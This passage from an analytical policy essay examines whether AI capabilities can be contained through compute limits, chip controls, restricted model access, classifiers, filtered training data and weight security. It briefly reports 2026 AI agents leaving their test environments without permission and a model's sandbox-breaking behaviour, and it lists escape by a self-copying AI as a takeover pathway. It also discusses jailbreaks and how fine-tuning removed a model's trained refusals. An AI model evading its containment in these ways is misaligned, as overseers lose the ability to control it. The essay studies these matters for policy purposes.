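| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* | 16 or 60 times, depending on the average | 2 to 200, around an overall guess of 20 | Models from 2023 to 2025, including post-training |

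In *pre-training*, the long first stage, a model learns to predict text. *Post-training* teaches it to follow instructions and reason through problems. Post-training has improved quickly, so an estimate that leaves it out will probably be too low.

The estimates also measure different things. Scher looks at *catch-up*, or how quickly others can reach a capability with less compute once somebody has reached it. Those who follow know that the goal is achievable, and they can train on text that the earlier model generated. Progress may be slower at the frontier, where nobody has reached the capability before. Catch-up matters more for a government trying to stop a known capability from spreading.

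For each of a range of scores on a general index of AI ability, Scher found the models that had reached the score with less compute than any before them and fitted a line through them. Each line is based on only a few models, and the results vary widely. The compute needed fell 30,000-fold a year for a score of 45, but only about twofold a year for a score of 50. The median was 16-fold a year, while an average weighted by his own judgement of each line was 57-fold, which he rounded to 60.

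A critic of the analysis suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, had produced the high figure. Scher removed both and still got 44, with the median unchanged, and the critic withdrew the point. The critic still thought the method was unreliable because its results were so scattered, and added that newer models are more likely to be tuned to the tests. Even so, the critic expected the compute needed to match one of DeepSeek's 2025 models to fall about 13-fold in a year, and Scher thought that quite likely.

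The lower estimates have their own weaknesses. Ho and colleagues assumed that all companies had equally good methods at any given time. If companies with better methods also tend to use more compute, or less, the study's calculation attributes progress to the wrong cause. Epoch AI accepts that this could make the true rate up to nine times slower than the study found. Epoch AI's best guess of ten times a year seems reasonable, but setting a legal limit that is safe only at that exact rate would be unwise.

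Much of this progress may come from better data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared improvements in model design since GPT-2 (2019) with improvements in training text. The older text collection held about nine billion tokens (words or parts of words) from pages that Reddit users had linked to. The newer one was drawn from the whole internet, with a trained program picking out useful pages. On what they call a naive interpretation of their small-scale test, most of the progress up to 2024 came from better data.

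*Distillation*, in which a small model is trained on the outputs of a larger one, is an extreme case. DistilBERT kept 97 per cent of the ability of an earlier language model, BERT, with 3 per cent of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train BERT itself. Distillation therefore greatly reduces the compute needed to copy an existing capability, but someone must first train the larger model. A limit would close this route if it held everywhere, but not if it bound only some countries.

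### From 10^26 to 10^24

Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10^26 FLOP to train today. If the requirement falls by a factor *g* each year, the time until 10^24 is enough is:

years = log(10^26 / 10^24) / log(*g*) = 2 / log₁₀(*g*)

| Yearly fall in compute | Time to halve | Years until 10^24 FLOP is enough | Years until 10^22 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 7.6 months | 4.2 | 8.4 |
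| 6 times | 4.6 months | 2.6 | 5.1 |
| 10 times | 3.6 months | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 60 times | 2.0 months | 1.1 | 2.2 |

In a month, a thousand chips can perform 10^24 operations and two servers can perform 10^22. Even at the slowest rate in the table, enforcing a chip-based limit would therefore mean searching for individual servers within a decade. Governments could lower the limit each year, but this would restrict more and more harmless work.

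The calculation assumes a steady rate of improvement, but there is little reason to expect one. Researchers could run out of improvements long before they achieve a 10,000-fold reduction, or find a new method that achieves it all at once.

### Cheaper chips

Better chips reduce the money and the number of chips a training run takes, though not the number of operations. According to Pilz and colleagues, the computing a dollar buys doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. Chips that work with shorter, less precise numbers increased it by as much as another factor of ten. Newer chips are also faster. Nvidia's B200 scores 2.3 times as high as the older H100 on the American export scale, so a developer would need to fit fewer of them in a hidden building.

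The price of computing falls more slowly than algorithms improve. One estimate is that 10^26 operations cost about $520 million to rent. If algorithms improved threefold a year and computing prices stayed the same, the cost of the same capability would fall to $5.2 million in 4.2 years. If computing prices also halved every two years, it would take 3.2 years.

Prices may not fall that smoothly, because a shortage can keep chips expensive for several years even while each new generation is faster. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* listed one analysis that found demand for AI output was growing much faster than the capacity to supply it, and another that found memory had risen to nearly two-thirds of AI chips' component cost.

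### Training across distant sites

In *distributed training*, each site trains its own copy of the model and exchanges results with the others only after many steps. For a model with 100 billion weights, one exchange takes about 27 minutes over a one-gigabit-per-second internet connection, which is impractical after every step but tolerable a few times a day.

In late 2024 the company Prime Intellect finished training a model with 10 billion weights in this way, using up to 112 H100s spread over several countries. The run took about 6 × 10^22 operations, a seventeenth of the 10^24 limit. Barnett cites further research published in 2026 by both leading AI companies and smaller groups.

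Spreading chips across many sites does not reduce the total computing a training run needs. If each chip achieves 4 × 10^14 operations a second, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 7,900 chips a full year. Housing them 16 to a room would take about 500 rooms, which would be very hard to organise in secret. A run of 10^24 operations would need only five such rooms. Distributed training therefore becomes a serious problem for inspectors mainly after better algorithms have reduced the amount of computing needed.

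Barnett discusses several possible responses. Governments could cap the memory of unmonitored clusters, since the simplest methods require every site to hold the whole model. Ordinary training uses about 16 bytes of memory per weight, so 16 H100s with 80 gigabytes each can hold at most 80 billion weights. Methods that split a model between sites would weaken this cap. Governments could also lower the permitted size of a cluster, ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, or leave the search to intelligence agencies. A skilled operator might disguise the traffic.

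### How soon does frontier performance reach a home computer?

In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single gaming card costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the best in the world had been 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, OpenAI's o1 scored 52 in December 2024 on an index that combines several tests. The following July, the Chinese company Alibaba released a Qwen model with about 30 billion weights that scored 53 and could run on such a card. On a test of advanced science questions, it scored 71 per cent to o1's 75. Epoch AI warns that developers may tune small models to particular tests, so the lag in practical use may be longer.

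Larger open-weight models follow the best closed models more closely, although they need more than one card. Since January 2026, they have trailed by four months on average, according to Epoch AI. The average gap was about as large as the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

These lags are much shorter than most of the times in the worked example because a company with a large cluster has already done the training. If somebody with more hardware publishes the result, an individual who wants a dangerous capability doesn't have to wait for training to become cheap.

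### Large companies gain too

The same efficiency improvements that help small developers also help the largest ones. Pilz and colleagues call the falling cost of a given capability the *access effect*, and the rising performance available for a given budget the *performance effect*. In their example, a large company reaches "Capability X" first, followed by a medium-sized company and then an individual as efficiency improves. By the time the individual reaches it, the large company has developed more advanced capabilities.

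Suppose the individual can afford a thousandth of the compute with which the large company first reached Capability X. If methods become ten times as efficient each year, the individual has to wait three years. Meanwhile, the compute used for the biggest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). At that rate, after three years the large company would have 125 times as much compute as at the start, and methods a thousand times as efficient.

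Large companies may also keep their best methods to themselves. OpenAI published the details of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing about how it built GPT-4 in 2023. Such secrecy could slow small developers considerably, according to *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), but in the paper's model they still catch up in the long run as long as the whole field shares some progress.

This gives governments a reason to watch the companies with the most compute, since most dangerous capabilities, except those of small specialised models, should appear there first. It also gives those companies a chance to use their better models for defence, for instance to find and fix software flaws before weaker models can exploit them.

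But being ahead doesn't protect anyone by itself. Some tasks have a ceiling. Programs could read handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy by the early 2000s, and improvements since then have made little practical difference. A model that is good enough to help someone make a pathogen remains dangerous even when a better model exists. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that a somewhat weaker model helped to design.

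### Do algorithmic gains depend on scale?

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) question whether small developers have gained as much as the usual estimates imply. They trained small language models, removed well-known algorithmic improvements one at a time or together, and measured how much more compute the models needed. All the tested improvements combined reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 10, whereas Ho and colleagues had estimated a 22,000-fold reduction between 2012 and 2023.

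The explanation they propose is that some methods save more in large training runs than in small ones. Suppose a model's avoidable error falls in proportion to *C*^(−*a*) under an old method and *C*^(−*b*) under a new one, where *C* is the training compute. To match a new model trained with compute *C*, the old method needs more compute by a factor that grows as:

*C*^(*b*/*a* − 1)

If *a* and *b* are equal, the saving is the same at every size. If *b* is larger, the saving grows with the size of the training run. Gundlach and colleagues found such a difference between the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the LSTM, which it replaced. The transformer was about 8 times as efficient at one level of error and 29 times as efficient at a lower one. Extended to the large training runs of 2023, their results imply a saving of about 350-fold from this change and 3,360-fold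 from all the changes they counted.

These results could mislead anyone who uses past trends to predict how quickly a capability will spread. A researcher who compares each year's largest transformer with an LSTM will see the transformer's advantage grow every year even if nobody invents anything, but that growth doesn't help a developer who already uses transformers. For very small runs of 10^16 FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithms improved only about 20-fold over the decade, less than chips did.

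The changes that helped equally at every scale reduced the training compute needed by a factor of only 2.6 in 11 years. At that rate, a hundredfold reduction would take more than 50 years. This almost certainly underestimates progress in small models, because the calculation leaves out better data and the study did not cover post-training. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about the same training compute as GPT-3 and did far better on a broad test of knowledge.

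The LSTM experiments also require a very long extrapolation, since they stopped below 10^17 FLOP, about five orders of magnitude short of the runs they are meant to explain. The pattern may be partly a result of where researchers looked. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that the field developed methods suited to large training runs because compute was growing. Under a long-term cap, researchers might work more on methods suited to small runs. Gundlach and colleagues expect a cap to slow algorithmic progress. It might do so for some years, but it would also give people a reason to find ways around it.

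### When running a model takes a lot of compute

Some models give better answers if they work on a problem for longer, which is called *inference scaling*. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to these reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in training compute, though the models cost much more to run. A limit on training can fail to restrict this gain at all. But a capability that takes a lot of compute each time someone uses it still depends on hardware, even after the weights have leaked.

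How much this helps depends on the task. A model performs roughly two operations per active weight for each token it generates. With 100 billion active weights, an attempt that takes 10 million tokens uses 2 × 10^18 operations. A chip that achieves 4 × 10^14 operations a second, a high estimate for generating text, finishes in under an hour and a half. If the model succeeds only once in 10,000 attempts, one chip needs about 19 months to make that many attempts, while a thousand chips need about 14 hours.

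Hardware therefore limits people who need many attempts, many copies or quick results. A company that wants thousands of copies of a model to do AI research needs a data centre, and so does an attacker who has to find software flaws faster than defenders fix them. Barnett notes that dangerous amounts of inference may be possible only on large clusters that inspectors already monitor.

The need for hardware is much less limiting for someone who needs a single good answer and can wait for it. Even an answer that took a lot of computation to produce is easy to copy, and developers can train a smaller model on the output of long reasoning so that it reaches the same answer more directly. The cost of running models has also fallen fast. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token for equal performance dropped more than tenfold between April 2023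 and March 2025.

### Barnett's closing window

In *The Closing Window* (August 2026), Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asks how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide to restrain it. He starts from a training limit like the one Scher and colleagues proposed, then describes 15 ways this could happen and judges how easily governments could reverse each one.

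| Barnett's judgement | Pathways |
|---|---|
| Reversible | Operators defeat the monitoring of chips; AI companies gain too much influence; states refuse international verification; threats against violators lack credibility |
| Difficult to reverse | Existing chips spread too widely to track; chip production spreads; distributed training improves; restrictions on research fail; society comes to depend on AI; power spreads among more states |
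| Almost impossible to reverse | Algorithms keep improving; new methods or inference scaling make training limits obsolete; someone develops a catastrophically dangerous model; someone releases one; an AI system escapes that can copy itself and survive without human help |

The pattern makes sense because governments can change a policy or, at great expense, collect chips, but they can't make researchers forget a method. The ratings are one author's judgement, though, and some are debatable. For example, states that refuse inspection may keep refusing for decades, as the history of the Biological Weapons Convention suggests.

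The pathways also make each other worse. Untracked chips are more dangerous if distributed training works well, and better algorithms make each untracked chip more useful. Barnett sees no clear point of no return, because nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, and nobody knows what a model will be able to do until its developer has trained it. He therefore wants governments to act early.

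He recommends that they find existing stocks of chips and require new chips to verify their location before they will work. He also recommends limiting direct sales to small buyers and offering those buyers cloud computing instead. He would also have them keep chip production concentrated, fund ways to monitor how chips are used, make developers report capabilities and incidents, and begin exchanging information between rival states, above all the United States and China. He stresses that none of this would stop AI development now.

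That restraint makes his programme easier to accept but leaves a large gap, because none of his immediate recommendations would slow improvements in algorithms, which he considers almost impossible to reverse. He would restrict research only after governments had agreed to restrain AI, possibly by keeping track of leading researchers and interviewing them about their work. Until then, the option he wants to preserve would lose value every year. His claim that the costs are small is also doubtful for universities and small companies, which would have to rent from a few large providers.

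### Delay as time to build defences

Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy, argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that, as the cost of AI falls, keeping a capability scarce permanently would require more and more intrusive controls. She proposes that governments instead study the danger and strengthen defences against it during what she calls the *adaptation buffer*, the time between a capability's first appearance in the most advanced models and its wide availability.

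Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, go further in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They prefer *resilience*, which means making society better able to prevent, absorb and recover from harm, no matter who has the technology. They argue that restrictions limiting AI to a few companies are hard to enforce, concentrate power and create single points of failure. They point to software security, where tools that find flaws automatically have helped defenders as well as attackers.

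Chip controls can lengthen an adaptation buffer even if they can't last, so the disagreement with Barnett is only about whether a defence will be available when the time runs out. There probably will be one for many cyberattacks, since a company can repair a flaw once it knows about it. Barnett is thinking mainly of AI that people can't control, against which nobody has a defence ready. Pilz and colleagues take a position in between. They favour preparing for most capabilities to spread, but want governments to place early restrictions on those that strongly favour an attacker.

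The worked example suggests a buffer of one to four years if an attacker has to train the model, but the current average is four months if a company publishes a comparable open-weight model. Defences can take longer than planned to prepare. American officials missed their deadline just to revise the rules for screening DNA orders, one of the simpler defences against biological misuse.

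## Can access to an AI capability be controlled without controlling the chips?

A developer that has trained a dangerous model can lengthen the adaptation buffer by restricting who may use the model. Two American companies did so in 2026 with models that were unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, offered Claude Mythos Preview only to approved organisations. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra widely but kept its most advanced cyber functions for selected testers. Neither company's restrictions limited anyone's access to chips. Such restrictions work only while the developer controls every copy of the weights, so the most serious failure would be someone making an unauthorised copy.

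### Keeping the weights and selling the answers

When a developer serves a model remotely, the customer sends a request over the internet, the developer's servers run the model, and only the answer comes back. The developer can read the requests, replace the model with a safer version, or cut the customer off.

Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names 11 outside partners that received Mythos Preview at its launch in April 2026, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic charged $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, and set aside up to $100 million in free credits.

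The aim of the restriction was to let defenders repair their software before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June. The company then admitted about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, if they met its security requirements. It predicted that many other AI companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, so it saw the restriction as temporary.

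A developer can quickly withdraw a model that users access remotely, as Anthropic did after an unusual order from the American government. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 to approved users and Claude Fable 5, the same model with stricter safeguards, to the public. On 12 June the government used export control powers to bar all foreign nationals from both, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. The company announced the same day that it was shutting off both models for everyone, because it saw no other way to be sure of complying. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's analysis, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises AI companies to consider whether they need ways to check users' nationality.

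The government later lifted the restrictions. Whether or not the order was wise, export officers could not have recalled smuggled chips or downloaded weights in an afternoon.

Unauthorized people can still gain remote access to a restricted model. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that a small group began using Mythos Preview through a contractor's environment on the day it was announced. According to Fortune (2026), Bloomberg reported that the group had not used the model for cyberattacks but still had access later that month. Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems.

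Such leaks become more likely as the list of users grows. If each of 200 organisations had a 1 per cent chance of letting an outsider in over a year, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87 per cent. But the reports about Mythos Preview describe people using the model, not taking its weights, and a developer that discovers this kind of leak can close it.

### Checking who the customer is

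OpenAI rates how dangerous its models are under an internal safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. A model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra was the first model the company placed at that level. OpenAI released it in September 2026 but initially limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers. Fortune (2026) reported that the testers included the American government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, but that OpenAI would not name them. Outsiders therefore can't judge how well the testers guard their accounts.

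Next in line were members of Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for approved security professionals. The Daybreak Blue tier gives defenders the company's general models with looser safeguards, and the Daybreak Red tier adds models specially trained for cybersecurity, including for testing attacks. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), the company verifies applicants' identities, restricts what they may use the model for, monitors them and requires legal attestations. Since September 2026, individual members have also needed a hardware security key, a small device that proves who is logging in. When choosing members, OpenAI also considers how much an applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more widely.

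In November OpenAI offered a stronger model, GPT-6 Cyber, first to a limited number of Daybreak Red customers. OpenAI says "thousands" of professionals take part in Daybreak, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*.

A developer can check a customer's identity but still has to guess what the customer will do. Israel knew which governments were buying Pegasus, and some of them misused it. AI developers have one advantage over an exporter, because they can monitor how an approved customer uses the model and withdraw access. But vetting customers does not control the model's own behaviour, and in 2026 developers' own AI agents left their test environments without permission.

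Vetting also keeps out people with good reasons to use the model. Some security researchers complained that even the limits on Daybreak Blue left them at a disadvantage against attackers using open-weight models with the safeguards removed. Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and developers will probably need the most advanced cyber tools. A company could not vet that many as carefully as it vetted the first 50.

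### Handing over results instead of the model

A developer can reach more defenders by giving them a model's output without direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a product that scans a customer's code with Mythos 5 and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs. The customer can't ask the model to write an attack, because the product accepts only code to scan. Anthropic was also helping security companies build Mythos 5 into their own products in this way. Under a similar rule, OpenAI's partners use its cyber models on behalf of clients, but the clients don't get access themselves.

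This seems the best of the access controls for tasks with a clear, harmless product. It suits a company that wants its software repaired, but not a researcher who needs to ask open-ended questions. The results also need protecting. Until the flaws were repaired, a list of 10,000 serious ones would help even an attacker who had no AI model. Anthropic says that checking, reporting and repairing flaws now takes longer than finding them, so such lists could remain dangerous for some time.

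### Refusals and traffic filters

Developers also try to make models safe to offer to people they haven't vetted. During post-training, they reward a model for refusing dangerous requests so that it learns to refuse them. They also run *classifiers*, separate programs that check the requests and answers passing through the servers and block suspicious ones.

Fable 5 relies heavily on classifiers. When one detects a risky request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older and weaker model answers instead. Anthropic expected this to happen in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions and accepted that some harmless requests would be caught, according to iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use*. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the November version, Fable 5.2, blocked about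 55 per cent fewer requests in early testing than the version before it. Anthropic says the new version's safeguards are just as strong.

A *jailbreak* is a technique that gets a model to do something its safeguards should prevent. Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic, the American and British governments and private testers spent thousands of hours looking for jailbreaks. They found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. But Anthropic suspects no developer can currently prevent every jailbreak, and it expects somebody to find universal ones eventually. It tries to make them hard to develop, and it keeps customers' data for 30 days so it can detect and stop attacks that succeed.

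A jailbreak also seems to have prompted the June order. Anthropic believed the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company reviewed a demonstration in which the technique was used to find a few minor, already known flaws, and said other public models could find them without a jailbreak. The government's letter gave no details, so this account comes from a company with a product to defend. Its broader complaint is still reasonable, because if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no developer could keep one on sale.

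In OpenAI's own tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests designed to get round its refusals, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through fell from 41 per cent to 8.5 per cent, a large improvement but still a failure rate that would be unacceptable for a lock on a nuclear warhead.

A developer can also easily remove a trained refusal. OpenAI built GPT-5.6-Cyber by training GPT-5.6 Sol further, both to reduce its refusals and to improve its skills. It then gave several versions the same kinds of advanced cyber requests.

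| Version | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the usual filters | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters (Daybreak Blue) | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber (Daybreak Red) | 95.0% |

Switching off the filters made almost no difference here, because the model itself still refused. Further training then removed nearly all the refusals. Sol did at least as well as GPT-5.6-Cyber on some of OpenAI's tests of finding and exploiting flaws, so most of the dangerous ability was already in Sol, and the extra skills training can't explain much of the change.

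Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* states that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Fable 5.2 is sold to the public and Mythos 5.2 only to vetted organisations because their safeguards differ. Anyone who stole the weights behind Fable 5.2 would therefore also have those behind Mythos 5.2.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

A more thorough approach is to stop the model from learning the dangerous material at all. Before pre-training, a program searches the training text for documents on a chosen subject, such as how to make pathogens more dangerous, and removes them. Nobody can then get the knowledge just by removing the model's refusals, because the model never learned it.

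The most detailed public test is *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, filtering text related to biological threats out of the training data for some of them. The filtered models did much worse on tests of this subject but as well as the others on unrelated tasks. The researchers then tried to add the missing knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models protected by earlier methods.

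That is a real advance, but the attack the filtered models resisted was small. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so the whole attack needed about 1.2 × 10^19 operations. A single chip that achieves 4 × 10^14 operations a second could finish in under nine hours. The filtered models could also use dangerous information supplied with the question, for instance from a search engine. They were also far smaller than the leading models of 2026, which may be better at working out what the filter removed.

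Filtering training data works better for removing facts than general skills. A model that has never read about a pathogen may not be able to guess its properties, but a model that can repair software can also work out how it fails. Anthropic describes Mythos Preview's strength in cybersecurity as a direct result of its general coding ability. SecurityWeek reports that the company avoided training a later model, Opus 5, on offensive cyber tasks, but its cyber skills still rose as it improved in other ways. Although this was a choice of training tasks rather than a test of filtering, it suggests that removing documents about hacking would achieve little unless the developer also accepted a model that was worse at programming.

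Filtering is also hard to reverse for users who should have the knowledge. Anthropic can sell one model to both the public and vaccine researchers, with different safeguards for each. If it had filtered the biology out, it would have needed to train a second model for the researchers, or at least train the first one much further.

### Making released weights resist changes

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, traffic filters and identity checks no longer apply, because users run the model on their own machines. The model is still trained to refuse some requests, but users can undo this with further training. Some researchers are therefore trying to build safeguards that survive such training.

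During training, Tamirisa and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, repeatedly simulated attempts to restore a dangerous ability and adjusted the weights so that those attempts would fail. They reported that the safeguard survived tests with hundreds of steps of further training. But Qi and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, found that small changes to such tests could make safeguards of this kind fail, and warned that it is very easy to overestimate a safeguard's durability.

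An attacker who holds the weights has a large advantage. A developer that learns of a new jailbreak can update the model on its own servers within hours, but it can't update copies on other people's computers or see what attackers try on them. A permissive action link can disable a warhead after several wrong codes, but a similar lock on a model file wouldn't work because the attacker can go back to an untouched copy. Tamper resistance may still make misuse difficult enough to stop casual attempts, but it isn't strong enough to justify publishing a model that would be dangerous without it.

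### Why copying is decisive

The IAEA's material accounting can detect the theft of a kilogram of plutonium if the measurements are good enough. The same method would not detect the theft of model weights, because copying them leaves the original in place. The developer therefore has to notice the copying as it happens.

The biggest open-weight models are about one terabyte, which takes a little over two hours to send over a connection of one gigabit per second. Two servers with eight H100s each have a total of 1,280 gigabytes of GPU memory, enough to hold such a model. If a company limited the data leaving its servers to 10 megabits per second, the transfer would take more than nine days, which would give the security team time to notice it.

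The research institute RAND has defined five levels of security for model weights. A company at level 3 can probably stop criminal gangs and its own dishonest employees, while the higher levels cover attacks by states. Belfield (2024) wrote in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that no company had reached level 3. Developers have since strengthened their defences. For Astra, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) mentions stricter isolation of its systems and encryption of checkpoints, the copies of the weights that a developer saves during training. An outsider cannot tell from these measures whether the company could now stop a determined intelligence agency.

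Sharing a model's weights with a trusted group is riskier than sharing access to the model. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers. Within about a week, somebody had posted them online for anyone to download. Meta had checked the applicants much as Anthropic and OpenAI later checked theirs, but it had no way to take the weights back.

A developer might later decide that a model was too dangerous to exist. Barnett argues that the developer could delete the model but probably couldn't prove to other governments that it had deleted every copy. Ordinary training makes many copies because developers run instances of the model on different chips and save checkpoints along the way. At 16 bytes per weight during training, a model with a trillion weights needs at least 200 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A cluster of 100,000 such chips could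 hold up to 500 copies at once, though fewer in practice because the chips also need memory for the data they are processing.

Tamper-proof records of the training would help, but Barnett doubts that they would prove every copy of the weights had been deleted. Someone might extract the weights without leaving a record, which would be much easier for the developer than for an outside thief. He calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem and concludes that it would be far easier to avoid training such a model. If a developer did train one, he thinks governments would at least have to monitor how it used its chips, and even that might be too late if someone had already taken a copy.

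Production records helped inspectors to confirm South Africa's disarmament, but the production record of a model shows only that the model once existed.

Encryption could reduce the problem. If every copy of the weights were encrypted and only a few guarded devices held the key, destroying the key would make all the copies useless. But a chip has to decrypt the weights to use them, so other governments would still have to trust that no readable copy had ever left a chip. The sealed enclosures in Petrie and colleagues' design raise the same problem of trust.

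### Learning from a model's answers

A competitor can also copy some of a model's abilities by distillation, which requires the model's answers but not its weights. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

If each exchange produced 1,000 tokens, they collected 16 billion tokens in total. That is about a thousandth of the 14.8 trillion tokens on which DeepSeek trained its V3 model, so the answers could only have supplemented ordinary training. They would still have been cheap, since 16 billion tokens of output would cost $2 million even at the launch price of Mythos Preview.

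How much a competitor can learn in this way depends on the task. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) found that small models trained on ChatGPT's answers copied its style convincingly but gained little knowledge or skill beyond the tasks in their training examples. Step-by-step reasoning seems to transfer better. In January 2025 DeepSeek trained a model with 32 billion weights on the output of its larger R1 model, and the smaller model scored 72.6 per cent on a difficult mathematics competition. It scored only 47 per cent when DeepSeek trained it by trial and error instead.

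Refusals and filters limit what a competitor can copy, because nobody can train on an answer the model never gave. But if skill at hacking follows from skill at coding, as Anthropic says, a competitor could train its own model on the permitted coding answers, a method called distillation, and get some of the hacking ability too. Anthropic gave Fable 5 a classifier that looks for large-scale distillation. It also added a measure that secretly makes the model less useful when it detects somebody building a rival frontier model. This is troubling because a customer wrongly suspected of this would get worse answers and not know why.

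Serving only vetted customers is probably a stronger defence, since 24,000 fraudulent accounts would stand out in a programme with 200 members. But it rules out selling the model to the public.

### Other developers' models

A company can restrict access to its own model but not to anyone else's. If the four-month average lag that Epoch AI found for open-weight models applied to cyber skills, an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview would have appeared around August 2026. In June, Anthropic forecast a longer lag, which covered closed models as well as open ones.

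The four-month average lag probably isn't a good guide to a single dangerous skill. Epoch AI measures general ability, and a developer can do well on general tests while lagging further behind in the long, complicated work of breaking into a protected system. The lag could also be shorter for a skill that a developer trains deliberately. Either way, the restricted model becomes less valuable to the people kept out of it even while the restriction holds, and better algorithms make an equivalent model cheaper to train every year.

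The Mythos and Astra programmes therefore depend on other developers, though the programmes' access rules don't show this. Even if Anthropic ran its programme perfectly, the programme would become pointless once a competitor published comparable weights. Preventing that would take laws or agreements that bind every developer able to train such a model, or limits on the chips they use.

### How much of this is free of hardware?

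Controlling access to a model depends partly on physical security, even when customers can reach the model only over the internet, because it still runs on chips in a building with guards and locked server rooms. If a thief could steal a server and read its memory, identity checks on customers would not stop the thief from getting the model. Anthropic sold Mythos Preview directly and through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so its security depended on more than one company.

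Export controls depend on chips being scarce, whereas remote access depends on the developer physically guarding particular machines. Remote access would still work as a control if chips were very cheap, as long as the weights stayed on those machines. Cheap chips would weaken this control indirectly, though, because more companies could train an equivalent model and anyone who stole the weights could run them more easily.

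| Control | Does it need guarded machines? | What remains after someone copies the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Remote access | Yes | Nothing |
| Customer checks and restricted functions | Yes | Nothing |
| Supplying results only | Yes | Nothing |
| Traffic filters | Yes | Nothing |
| Trained refusals | No | The refusals, until someone trains them away |
| Filtered training data | No | The gap in knowledge, until someone fills it |
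| Tamper resistance | No | Some extra cost to an attacker |

The strongest controls in the table all depend on guarded machines. The rest are built into the weights and don't depend on where the model runs, but they only delay someone who has a copy of the weights and some skill. Distillation and rival models can defeat both kinds of control because they don't require the original weights.

Guarding a data centre also leaves the developer free to do as it likes. The security controls on Anthropic's servers keep customers and thieves away from Mythos, as a permissive action link keeps a rogue crew from firing a warhead. They can't make Anthropic refuse a customer, keep a safeguard switched on or decline to train the next model. In June 2026 the government had to send the company a letter to make it withdraw a model it wanted to keep selling.

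## Why are institutional controls harder to design, and when do they work?

The letter that made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worked because Anthropic obeyed it, since the government had no physical control over the company's servers. Institutional controls depend on people who could break a rule but choose not to, because they agree with it or fear the consequences. Whoever designs such a rule has to define what it forbids, find breaches, deal with outsiders who never accepted it, and leave time to act before the damage is permanent. These tasks are all easier when the capability depends on a scarce physical input.

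### What a physical input contributes

Negotiators can write nuclear limits as numbers, so two laboratories that distrust each other can measure the same uranium sample and agree on whether it is more than 20 per cent enriched. A ban on dangerous AI research would require someone to judge what the research is for or what it might lead to. The first definition of intrusion software had the same problem. A limit on computation, measured in FLOP, is also a number, but it weakens as better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given capability.

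Inspectors can also find a breach by comparing records of a material with the actual stock, but this check doesn't reveal a copied file, because copying leaves the original in place.

A treaty binds only the states that join it. If members control something that outsiders need, they can make joining more attractive by refusing to supply it to outsiders. Countries joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty partly to get help with nuclear power. Countries that agree only to stop a line of research have nothing similar to withhold from a country that stays out, and that country may benefit from their restraint.

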